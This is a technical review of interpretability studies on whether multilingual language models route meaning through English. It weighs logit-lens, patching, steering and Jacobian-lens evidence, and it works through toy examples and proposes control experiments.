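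In one example, Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, into Devanagari. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens shows "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appear. To measure how common this is, Gurgurov and colleagues had five models transliterate about 130 words from Malayalam into five scripts. At each step of writing a word, they checked whether the lens's top token was a romanized piece of it with a probability above 0.1. The score for a layer is the average share of steps that pass:

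latent fraction = steps with a romanized piece on top / all steps in the word.

Romanized pieces appeared at appreciable rates in the last ten layers for all five target scripts, and the results were similar when Greek was the source.

The Latin-script tokens "ka" and "va" spell out the sound of *kaduva*, a Malayalam word. This readout is consistent with the model representing the word's pronunciation without going through English. Counting all Latin-script tokens as English would nonetheless treat these pieces as evidence for an English pivot.

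The tokenizer could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a state represents the sound "ka" without specifying a script. If the vocabulary has a token for Latin "ka" but only byte fragments for the target script, the sound can appear in readable form only as Latin "ka". Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama-2 for their illustration because its tokenizer has whole tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas Llama-3's splits them into bytes, which makes the readout hard to follow.

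That illustration is the best evidence that missing tokens aren't the whole explanation. Llama-2 had tokens for whole Devanagari characters, but the Latin pieces still came first. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the single token "adu" covers what Devanagari writes with a consonant and a vowel sign. A fairer test would use sounds that take one token in each script.

The matching rule may also raise the count. *RomanLens* checks for every substring of the romanized word, and a six-letter word has up to 21 of them, including single letters. Short Latin strings are common tokens that can rank high for unrelated reasons. Counting matches with the romanization of another word, chosen at random, would show how many to expect by chance. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the lens result as showing what can be decoded, not as causal evidence, and they use separate interventions to study how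 the models choose a script.

### Do errors happen in the last step?

If models find an answer in one language and then convert it into another, they could fail at either stage. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to find out which stage causes more errors. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

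They counted a word as solved if the readout at any layer before the last matched a correct translation in any language except the source. If the final answer was then wrong, they attributed the error to translation. Their measure is

share of errors due to translation = (words solved earlier − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 words in earlier layers but gets only 30 right at the end. Then 50 of its 70 errors, or 71%, count as translation failures.

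This share was more than half for 78% of language pairs in Llama and 65% in Aya. It was 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama. Bafna and colleagues conclude that models often find the right concept but fail to express it, especially in languages with little training data.

English appeared in the readouts less often than the pivot hypothesis might suggest. It made up 48.5% of the correct middle-layer outputs in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, with most of the rest in other widely used languages. Trinley and colleagues had found that English words dominated Llama's middle layers, but they were translating from English, which was not a source language here.

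These percentages also depend on how many translations the researchers accepted. Their lists had 12.9 words per concept for Russian, 7.5 for English and only one for Chinese, so a correct Chinese synonym that wasn't on the list would count as wrong.

The lists have an even larger effect on the diagnosis of errors. In the last layer, a Marathi answer had to match a word on a list averaging 2.3 accepted words. At any of several earlier layers, the readout could match any accepted word in 35 languages, about 200 words in total. A valid Marathi translation missing from the list would therefore look like a translation failure. Human raters found good coverage for Polish and Turkish, but those lists were longer, with about ten words per concept.

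Words of several tokens can also be hard to assign to one language. To read out the second token, Bafna and colleagues first give the model the token that its last layer chose, so an earlier layer's output can combine two languages. In one Hindi-to-Turkish example, they labelled the output 동물lar as Korean, though it joins the Korean word for "animal" to a Turkish plural ending. When they checked their language detector by hand on such intermediate outputs, it was right 80% of the time, counting any one of the languages in a mixture as a correct answer.

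Even with perfect lists, the diagnosis assumes that a correct word in the lens readout means the model has solved the task, and that the later layers start from that solution. A high rank doesn't establish either assumption. Llama might have a state that ranks "cat" first and still go from the concept to Marathi without using English. If it hasn't learned the Marathi word, it will fail in the same way.

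The practical conclusion is safer than the proposed mechanism, because a model that understands a Spanish word but can't express it in Marathi needs better Marathi output whether or not it goes through English. Researchers can test this without a lens by asking the model to translate the same Spanish word into English and into Marathi. If it gets only the English right, it probably understood the word. A small test by Bafna and colleagues also fits this conclusion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved about as many words in earlier layers as the smaller version but gave more correct final answers.

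### Do larger models work in each language separately?

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, also used the logit lens but reached a conclusion that conflicts with a general English pivot. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's own language with that of their English translations:

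log [p(native answers) / p(English answers)].

A value below zero means that English leads. In the middle layers, the value was below zero for the smaller models but tended to be above zero for larger ones. In Gemma 2 27B, the native language led from layer 22 onwards.

Lim and colleagues conclude that smaller models mostly work in a shared space close to English, while larger ones move into a separate subspace for each language. They consider this separation a disadvantage. English readouts were usually more accurate, and the languages where native answers led most strongly tended to have lower accuracy and less agreement with other languages. The separation could explain why even large models answer the same question differently in different languages.

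But part of the disagreement with earlier studies could come from scoring. Lim and colleagues score whole answers, often many tokens long, and adjust the probability for length. Suppose an English word is one token with a probability of 0.30, and its native counterpart is two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.40 and the second with a probability of 0.70 given the first. The native word scores lower than the English word if a study multiplies its two token probabilities (0.28), but higher if the study adjusts for length by taking their geometric mean (about 0.53).

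| Scoring rule | Native word | English word | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.40 | 0.30 | Native |
| Product of tokens | 0.28 | 0.30 | English |
| Average per token | 0.55 | 0.30 | Native |

Wendler and colleagues score the beginning of the word, Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and Lim and colleagues normalize by length. Multiplying penalizes languages that need more tokens per word. Length normalization removes that penalty but can favour the same languages, because later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones.

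This could also produce the link with accuracy. A language with little training data tends to have low accuracy, and its words tend to break into many tokens. If the later tokens are easy to predict, length normalization raises its native score. Low accuracy and a native-language lead would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Comparing languages with similar numbers of tokens per answer would test this explanation.

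Scoring alone doesn't explain why model size matters, since models in the same family generally share a tokenizer, but copying might. The questions list the possible answers in the native language, so the model has already seen those words but not their English translations. If larger models are better at preparing to copy from the prompt, their readouts will favour the native language even if they work out the answer in a shared space. Wendler and colleagues' repetition prompts, in which Chinese and Estonian rose early, suggest that copying can have this effect. Repeating the comparison with questions that don't list the answers would show how much of larger models' native-language lead remains.

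## Does the English reading survive interventions on the model?

A high rank for English words in the middle layers doesn't show that the model uses those words. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the middle-layer states and seeing what the model then writes.

### Two hypotheses, one readout

Wendler and colleagues found that English words such as "flower" rank first in Llama-2's middle layers, and Chinese words such as 花 rank first later. Two hypotheses fit this result. The English-word hypothesis is that the model selects the English word and then translates it into Chinese. The shared-concept hypothesis, which they preferred, is that the model works with a language-neutral concept, and "flower" ranks first because its readout row happens to match that concept best.

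To see where the hypotheses come apart, it helps to write a middle-layer state as a sum:

state = concept + language + everything else.

If the model uses English words, the language part is English in the middle layers, and later layers depend on it. If the model uses shared concepts, later layers need only the concept and an indication of the output language. The state may still lean towards English, but nothing depends on it. This leads to different predictions:

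| Intervention in the middle layers | Prediction if the model uses English words | Prediction if the model uses shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a concept using vectors taken from different languages | English vectors work best | Equally accurate vectors work equally well |
| Exchange the directions for two Chinese words | Little effect until the model has translated | As effective as exchanging the English ones |
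| Remove the English part and keep the concept | Worse answers in other languages | Little change |

Ambiguous words offer another test. English uses "bat" for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, while Spanish has *murciélago* and *bate*, and French has *chauve-souris* and *batte*. If a model passed on only the English word, it would sometimes translate *murciélago* as *batte*. It wouldn't make this mistake if it also passed on the right meaning, but then the English word would add little to the concept.

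### Patching the language and the concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out whether Llama-2-7B handles language and concept separately. In their illustration, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Both start with five solved examples. The researchers copied the state at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. The model's answer depended on the layer:

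| Layer patched | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book | Italian |

So the last position carried the output language from about layer 12, but the concept only from about layer 16. This pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts.

To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its state at a given layer and every later layer. When the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". The concept and the language can therefore vary independently.

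The copied state might still have held the German word *Buch*, which later layers then translated into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept across five prompts, whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a shared concept and a language part, then

average state = concept + average of the five language parts,

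and the concept survives. If each language has its own unrelated vector for "book", the average is a mixture that the model shouldn't be able to translate.

The model translated the average better than it did a single state. Averaging over five sets of examples for one language pair brought no gain, so the improvement didn't come only from evening out differences between examples. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which a word that the model represents poorly in one language is corrected by the others. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya-23-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. One of the five input words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, so copying may account for part of the gain, but it doesn't explain why the other four languages didn't interfere.

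This is good evidence against a separate translation process for each pair of languages, the alternative Dumas and colleagues set out to test. It favours a shared representation, but is much weaker evidence that this representation isn't English. If Llama had already converted all five inputs into the English "book", the average would contain the same English word five times and would work just as well.

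In an appendix, Dumas and colleagues add a check with Patchscopes, inserting the last-position state into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words. From layer 16, the model produced the source concept in the source prompt's output language, such as "libro", which agrees with the patching result. This is independent evidence about when the concept appears, because the method doesn't apply the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer state. It doesn't identify the language of the state, because the remaining layers still run after the insertion and could turn "book, in Italian" into "libro".

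A further experiment inserted averaged states into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those the model gave for the word itself, and sometimes closer. So the averaged states were useful for more than producing a single translated word.

These concepts all came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, so they all have common English names. Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the kind of concept they didn't study. Such concepts would be an especially useful test because English has no single word for the model to pass through.

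### Do English vectors steer better?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* compares English with other languages directly. Schut, Gal and Farquhar steered four models by adding a vector v to the hidden state:

new state = h + γv,

where γ sets the strength. To steer towards love, for example, v could be the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". They built a dataset of 72 target words with sentences and prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. A topic vector from one of these languages pushed the model towards the target word, and a separate vector pushed it towards the desired output language. A trial succeeded if the output included the target word and didn't become incoherent or repetitive.

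English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well in a truly universal space, and conclude that the models select these words in English. Differences in scoring can't easily explain the result, because vectors from all five languages were compared on how well they produced the same target word in the same output language.

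However, the English vectors might work best because of their quality. A model trained mostly on English may represent a concept more accurately in English sentences, so the English vector would contain more of the concept and less noise, and would work best even if later layers ignored its English part. Dumas and colleagues got better results from averaging, which suggests that quality does vary between languages. English vectors would also have a larger effect at the same γ if they were longer. A fairer comparison would average the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors and scale the result to the length of the English one. If the English vector still worked better, that would be much stronger evidence for the English-word hypothesis.

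Two other results from Schut and colleagues fit shared concepts better. The topic vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, although they also had a language-specific part. And when the researchers blended the states for the same fact in two languages, the model could still use the result. For a question about the capital of Canada, a blend of the Dutch and English states is

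α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + αDutch + (1 − α)English.

Accuracy on the blends generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, as this equation predicts. The models also tended to answer in English. A shared concept with a bias in the language part would produce both results, so the steering experiment is only moderate evidence for English words.

### English as a handle on code and images

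Languages can share a representation space that doesn't look English. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. In the middle layers, matching sentences had more similar states than unrelated ones, even in BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language. Yet the logit lens showed no clear language in BLOOM's middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers looked Chinese even when the input was English.

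These comparisons favour the view that languages share concepts in the model and that the training data determines which language's rows lie nearest. But similar states don't show that the model uses what they share, so Wu and colleagues also intervened by steering Llama 3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts towards positive or negative sentiment. One steering vector was the state for "Good" minus the state for "Bad", and the others used the corresponding words in Spanish and Chinese. The table gives the change in average sentiment compared with no steering.

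| Text | Intended change | Vector from the text's language | English vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | More negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Spanish | More positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | More negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Chinese | More positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |

Wu and colleagues' results don't reproduce the English advantage that Schut and colleagues found, but they are too noisy to rule one out. Every change is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs of that condition, and the Chinese vector lowered sentiment when it was supposed to raise it. This also weakens Wu and colleagues' description of English as about as effective as the text's own language, which would support the idea that concepts are shared across languages.

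The effects were much larger on code and images, where Wu and colleagues used readout rows directly. In Python, range(end) counts from zero, while range(start, end) also takes a starting point. For 159 calls of the short form, they added the row for "start" minus the row for "end" to Llama 2's state at the opening parenthesis. At the most effective strength of this addition, the model switched to the longer form in 67% of cases.

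The image experiment used Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both pictures and text. The model was shown two colours, and the intervention replaced the states for one of them with the row for a new colour word minus the row for the old one. In the best setting, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time. Requiring the untouched colour to stay the same rules out that the intervention simply made the model say the new word everywhere. In another model, a similar intervention on animal sounds shifted the answers about whether the animal was a mammal.

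So English readout rows point in directions that the models use even when the input isn't English text. This is strong evidence that the logit lens picks up more than an accident of the output matrix. It doesn't show that the model needs English, because Wu and colleagues didn't compare English colour words with Chinese or Spanish ones. The Python example separates the hypotheses even less well, because programmers already describe the function's arguments with the English words "start" and "end".

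### From 大 to 长

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct intervention on an English readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

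Even on this prompt, the choice of lens affects whether an English word ranks first. With the logit lens, the top token also went from "opposite" to "big" or "large" and then to 大. The tuned lens ranked 大 first throughout, with "big" lower down in some layers.

Gurnee and colleagues take the result to suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". Nanda is less sure, because he expects the vectors for a word and its translation to be similar apart from a component for the language. English rows may also be longer, which would help English tokens reach the top of a ranked list. He still thinks the work as a whole suggests that the model represents things in English by default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

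A toy model with both of these properties shows how much the swap can settle. Let a state have three numbers, for the concept "big", the concept "long", and the language (negative for English and positive for Chinese). The lens vectors are

big: (1.2, 0, −0.6)

大: (1, 0, 0.5)

long: (0, 1.2, −0.6)

长: (0, 1, 0.5)

The middle-layer state is (3, 0, 0), which contains the concept "big" but no language. "Big" scores 3.6 and 大 scores 3.0, so English leads only because its vectors are longer. Later layers add 1 to the language number, which puts 大 ahead, 3.5 to 3.0.

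Now swap "big" and "long" in the middle layer. The state contains 2.08 times the vector for "big" and −0.42 times the vector for "long". Exchanging these amounts means subtracting 2.5 times "big" and adding 2.5 times "long":

(3, 0, 0) − 2.5 × (1.2, 0, −0.6) + 2.5 × (0, 1.2, −0.6) = (0, 3, 0).

The English parts cancel, so only the concept changes. After the later layers add the language, 长 scores higher, 3.5 to 3.0. The swap used English vectors to change a Chinese answer, even though the state never contained anything English.

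The swap therefore answers the part of Nanda's objection that concerns vector length. If all English vectors are longer by the same factor, the amounts shrink by that factor and the swap doesn't change. Length could put "big" at the top of the list, but it can't explain why the swap changed the answer. The similarity between translations remains a problem, because the difference between the vectors for "long" and "big" may be nearly the same as the difference between those for 长 and 大. The experiment shows that the model uses a direction that distinguishes the two concepts, which we would expect under either hypothesis.

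The experiment still needs a control that swaps the vectors for 大 and 长 in the same layers. If the model uses shared concepts, the Chinese swap should work about as well as the English one. If it translates from English, the English swap should work in earlier layers and the Chinese swap only in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two-step questions and found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If English swaps took effect earlier than Chinese swaps by as much, that would be good evidence for translation.

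The lens also showed the word "Chinese" on the antonym prompt, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the language the model should translate into. In another experiment, they gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. So the name of a language can appear in the readout and affect answers to questions about that language without controlling the language of ordinary text. Swapping "Chinese" for "French" on the antonym prompt would test whether the name controls the output language there.

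### An English default before the content

Qian and Scherrer mapped the layers where language and content start to affect the output. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they used a state from a different sentence, an average over all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs.

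When the successful run translated into English, copying its state had little effect in Gemma 3 4B before layer 15. At layer 16, the output switched to English regardless of which sentence the state came from. The score for overlap with the English reference translation rose from 8.0 at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16 with a state from the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a state from another sentence. Adding the average difference instead worked about equally well, so a single direction was enough to produce the switch.

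The patch began to transfer content one layer later. To isolate this effect, Qian and Scherrer used pairs of runs with the same target language, so the patch couldn't change the language. At layer 17, the state from the same sentence began to improve the translation, while the state from another sentence made it worse. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from another question left accuracy near chance.

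Languages other than English mostly took effect much later, and less often. Patching switched 68% to 94% of outputs to English, but at most 44% from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Norwegian to Swedish. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
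| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over several layers.

Logit lens results are consistent with this map. When Gemma translated from English into Norwegian, the total probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 50% through layer 15, then rose to 81% at layer 17 and 94% at layer 19. Norwegian also uses the Latin script, so this rise could come from Norwegian tokens, but the probability of English function words such as "the" also rose, from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, before falling to 3% near the end. For translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10% or below through layer 23 and reached 38% at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers default to English and other widely used Latin-script languages.

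This agreement makes it unlikely that the English lead is an artefact of the readout, since patching measures what the model writes after all its layers have run. But the patches that produced English came from runs whose target language was English, so they don't by themselves show that English is a default in other runs. That conclusion also depends on the lens results and on English taking effect earlier than other target languages. In the lens examples, English was also the source language, so words in the prompt may have contributed to the English readout. Repeating those examples with Chinese as the source language would remove that explanation.

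The high probability of English function words is surprising, because Schut and colleagues found that Llama and Aya seldom went through English for such words. Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of each word in a generated sentence, while Qian and Scherrer looked only at the position where the translation begins. The English default may be strongest there and weaken once the model has some target-language text to continue.

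The map fits the shared-concepts hypothesis better than the alternative. At layer 16, the state contains enough to switch the output to English but has no measurable information about the sentence, so the English signal can't consist of the English words for that sentence. It looks more like a default setting for the language part of the state. However, the sentence's content appears while that default is still active, and the specific target language takes effect several layers later, so the model could select English words in between. One test would be to remove the English direction in those layers and check whether translations between other languages get worse.

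The order of the stages is less certain than the separation between language and content. In Llama-2-7B, Dumas and colleagues found that Italian took effect before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that specific languages other than English came after the content. The difference may come from the measure, since Dumas and colleagues scored only the next token, while Qian and Scherrer scored whole outputs. Qian and Scherrer also patched only the first step, and the rest of the prompt still specified the original language, so a patch could change the language of the first word but not of the whole sentence. The task may matter too, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order from theirs when models recalled facts.

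## Does a lens fitted on another language give another answer?

On the Chinese antonym prompt, the Jacobian lens read out the English word "big" from Claude's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues had fitted the lens on texts resembling the model's pretraining data. If most of those texts were in English, that may be part of why "big" ranked high.

*Sparse Readout Prism* fitted one Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on English web texts and another on Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states. One prompt, written in Chinese, gives Beijing as the capital of China and stops just before naming the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked 伦敦 ("London") first.

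On the antonym prompt, the English-fitted lens gave "large" at layers 24 and 26 and "big" at layer 29. At the same layers, the Chinese-fitted lens gave 大的 ("large" or "the large one") and then 大. Someone who had only one of these lenses might conclude that Qwen answers this question in the language that lens was fitted on.

### How the fitting text gets into the readout

The map of a Jacobian lens is an average over the fitting corpus. The later layers mostly turn a concept into English words in English text and Chinese words in Chinese text, so the averages for the two languages can differ even if the concept has the same direction in both.

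Suppose that one number in a state, x, stands for the concept of London. In English text, raising x by 1 raises the final score of "London" by 1 and that of 伦敦 by 0.2. In Chinese text, the two effects are the other way round. For a state in which x is 3, the lens gives these scores:

| Fitting corpus | "London" | 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| All Chinese | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 60% English, 40% Chinese | 2.04 | 1.56 |

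The state is the same in every row and isn't in any particular language. A lens fitted on a mixture of languages isn't neutral either, because the proportions of the mixture determine which word ranks first. A Jacobian lens estimates roughly what a state would lead the model to say in texts like those in the fitting corpus.

A tuned lens has a similar problem, because the outputs it learns to predict from Chinese text are usually Chinese.

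### How often the two lenses disagree

He and colleagues used 80 prompts from seven kinds of task and read each one at four layers. They fitted each lens on 100 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, and kept the random seeds and the rest of the procedure the same. On Qwen they chose layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 because the two lenses can give different tokens there, so the results don't describe the whole model. All lenses agree at the last layer because no mapping is needed there.

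On Qwen, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses ranked different tokens first for 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. On Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, they did so for 64% to 100%.

When He and colleagues refitted a lens on a different sample of text in the same language, the top token changed for only 1% to 10% of prompts. This is the best evidence that lenses fitted on different languages disagree because of the language, and not just because the samples differ.

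Some of the disagreements have nothing to do with language, since "big" and "large" also count as different tokens. A stricter count includes only differences in script. One lens on Qwen gave a token in Latin letters where the other gave one in Chinese characters on 39 of the 80 prompts, and on 9 out of 10 factual questions. The apparent language therefore depended on the lens for about half of the prompts. That is enough to undermine a claim based on a single lens, but it doesn't show that the corpus always determines the language.

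Comparing English with German avoids a difference in script. After leaving out words that look alike in both languages, He and colleagues found that lenses fitted on the two languages ranked different tokens first on 73 of 90 prompts.

They then tripled each corpus to 300 texts. If the disagreements came from too little text, they should have become rarer for both pairs of languages. Differences in script between the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses fell from 39 prompts to 33, but differences between the English-fitted and German-fitted lenses rose from 73 to 76.

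When the corpus grew, the reported language changed on eleven of the English–Chinese prompts, so individual readouts were less steady than these totals suggest. For coarser questions, 100 texts may be enough. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared how the Jacobian lens's token directions are arranged from layer to layer in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the pattern from a lens fitted on 100 texts closely resembled the pattern from one fitted on 1,000.

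The effect appears in ridge lenses as well as the Jacobian lens. Ridge lenses are related to the tuned lens and get their map by regression. When He and colleagues tested them on prompts that ask for a translation from English into Chinese, the English-fitted lens gave Latin letters and the Chinese-fitted one gave Chinese characters in 9 cases out of 10. The model was about to write Chinese in these cases, so the English-fitted lens was showing a different language from the requested answer.

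### Splitting a readout row into features

"London" and 伦敦 are different tokens with different readout rows, but the rows may have a lot in common. To find out how much, He and colleagues needed a description of the rows that didn't depend on either lens. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding matrix. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large stock of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

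row for token v = offset + Σ (amount of feature i in v) × (direction of feature i) + remainder.

The offset is the same for all tokens. In the dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B, each row uses at most 256 of 65,536 features. Many tokens can share a feature, and He and colleagues label a feature by looking at the tokens whose rows score highest on it.

The token's score, the dot product of its row with the mapped state h, splits in the same way:

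score of token v = offset · h + Σ (amount of feature i in v) × (direction of feature i · h) + remainder · h.

Subtracting one token's score from another's cancels the offset. He and colleagues report the remainder with every decomposition, so the parts always add up to the exact score. A large remainder means the features explain little of the score.

### One token with several senses

All senses of "bug" share one row. Suppose that this row is the sum of a direction for defects and a direction for insects. A state that extends 3 along the defect direction and 0 along the insect direction gives "bug" a score of 3. A state with the two numbers swapped gives the same score, although a different feature produces it.

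On the prompt about the programmer, "bug" leads "insect" by 20.37 logits, with 20.43 coming from the features and −0.06 from the remainder. The top features group words for defects and flaws, for crashes, and for debugging, and none of them is an insect feature.

With the prompt "The child watched a tiny crawling", He and colleagues compared "bug" with "error" instead. "Bug" scored 7.7 logits higher, and the main features in its favour had mosquitoes, bees and beetles among their top tokens. Here the features' contributions added up to only 6.2 logits, leaving almost a fifth of the difference unexplained.

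They tested the idea on 20 ambiguous words with labelled example sentences. For each sense, they used one set of sentences to pick the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it from the others. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most to the word's score. The table gives the average accuracy across senses.

| Model | Eight features per sense | Probe on the whole state |
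|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With shuffled sense labels, accuracy was about 0.41. The features therefore recover most of a distinction that the token's name doesn't show, but not all of it, since a simple probe that compares the whole state with the average state for each sense did better on every model. Unlike the probe, a short list of features lets a researcher see what separates the senses.

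He and colleagues tested how far a decomposition can be trusted in general by checking about 1,350 differences between scores in each of six models. The features alone got the sign right and came within half of the true size for 72% to 81% of the differences, compared with 58% to 67% for the best of six simpler methods. When they grouped the differences by size, the success rate ranged from 23% for the smallest to 97% for the largest.

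He and colleagues also removed single features from the state and measured how the scores changed. The changes matched the predictions well (r² of 0.83 to 0.93, against at most 0.06 for random directions). On the Qwen models, the changes were a third to two thirds larger than predicted, mainly because features overlap and removing one also removes part of others. They removed the features just before the scoring step and did not rerun any of the model's layers, so the experiment checks only the readout's arithmetic and doesn't show that the model computes with these features.

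### Do "London" and 伦敦 report the same thing?

In the London example, the same feature contributes most to the token's score under both lenses. It makes up 75% of the feature total for "London" with the English-fitted lens and 63% of the total for 伦敦 with the Chinese-fitted one. No other feature adds more than 1.7 logits. The two lenses use much the same information from the state but map it to tokens in different languages.

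When the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses ranked different tokens first, the same feature dominated both scores in 44% of the pairs on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral.

He and colleagues first summarized the result more strongly, saying that the same feature was dominant on 77 of 80 prompts. That count included prompts on which both lenses gave the same token, where agreement is almost automatic because both scores use the same row. A prompt also needed a match at only two of the four layers, so even a prompt with a change of script could qualify at layers where the lenses agreed. The lower figures leave out the identical tokens and are a better guide to what a disagreement means.

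In the other 56% of cases on Qwen, the lenses may still have found related content. A row can contain up to 256 features, and two translations may share several of them but differ in which is largest. One lens may also have shown the answer where the other showed a word like "the". Sorting the pairs into translations, synonyms and unrelated words would show how common each is.

Chance matches seem to be rare. Using the two-of-four rule, He and colleagues found no shared dominant feature in 159 comparisons with an unrelated token, and none in 240 comparisons between different prompts. They also tried prompts whose answers are the same in any language, six with digits and six with proper nouns. The dominant feature matched on five of the six prompts in each group, but the groups are too small to conclude much from one miss.

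But these comparisons don't show whether the match comes from the state or from the rows. The rows for "London" and 伦敦 contain fixed amounts of each feature. If the feature they share is by far the largest in both, it may dominate both tokens' scores for many states, including some that have nothing to do with London. A match would then mainly confirm that the two words are translations of each other. Scoring the same two tokens on unrelated prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

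Training the dictionary of features involves English text, although He and colleagues describe the dictionary as a reference that uses no corpus. It doesn't use translation pairs or the lenses' fitting texts. The training recipe runs the model on passages from WikiText-2, a set of English Wikipedia articles, and counts how often each token ranks among the top eight predictions. Half of the sampling during training follows these counts, and the other half treats all tokens equally. The recipe also adds a penalty for errors in the top token's score on those passages.

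English rows therefore have more influence on the dictionary than Chinese ones. This seems unlikely to create the link between "London" and 伦敦, but it could affect how often other pairs share a feature. A dictionary trained with equal sampling and without the penalty would be closer to the reference He and colleagues want.

A dictionary's features also depend on the random seed used in training. Across three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B that differed only in their seed, the median cosine between a feature and its closest match in another dictionary was about 0.33. The groups of tokens were more stable than the directions. For the same comparison between two tokens, the groups from two dictionaries had an overlap of 0.21 to 0.24 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.014 to 0.018 for unrelated comparisons. So the broad families of words recur, but a particular feature often doesn't. A dictionary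 with more and narrower features might also have separate ones for a city's English and Chinese names, which would lower the 44% even with the same model and lenses.

### What is left of the claim about English

The result matters most for claims that depend on a fitted lens, such as the one about Claude and "big". For these claims, the language of the top tokens can't count as evidence until someone fits the lens on other languages and finds the same thing. The result casts less doubt on the swap that turned 大 into 长, because the swap changed the model's answer, though a lens fitted on Chinese might have given similar directions Chinese labels.

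He et al. changed the lens but didn't run a swap of this kind, so the model's computation stayed the same and their results don't show whether Qwen works in Chinese, English or neither. If vectors from both lenses changed Qwen's answers equally well and at the same layers, that would be good evidence for a shared concept with two names. Repeating the comparison on a larger model would also help, because Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral are both small compared with Claude.

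The original case for an English pivot doesn't depend on a fitting corpus. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* did too. He and colleagues exempt both from their criticism. The patching experiments that separated language from content don't depend on a fitted map either.

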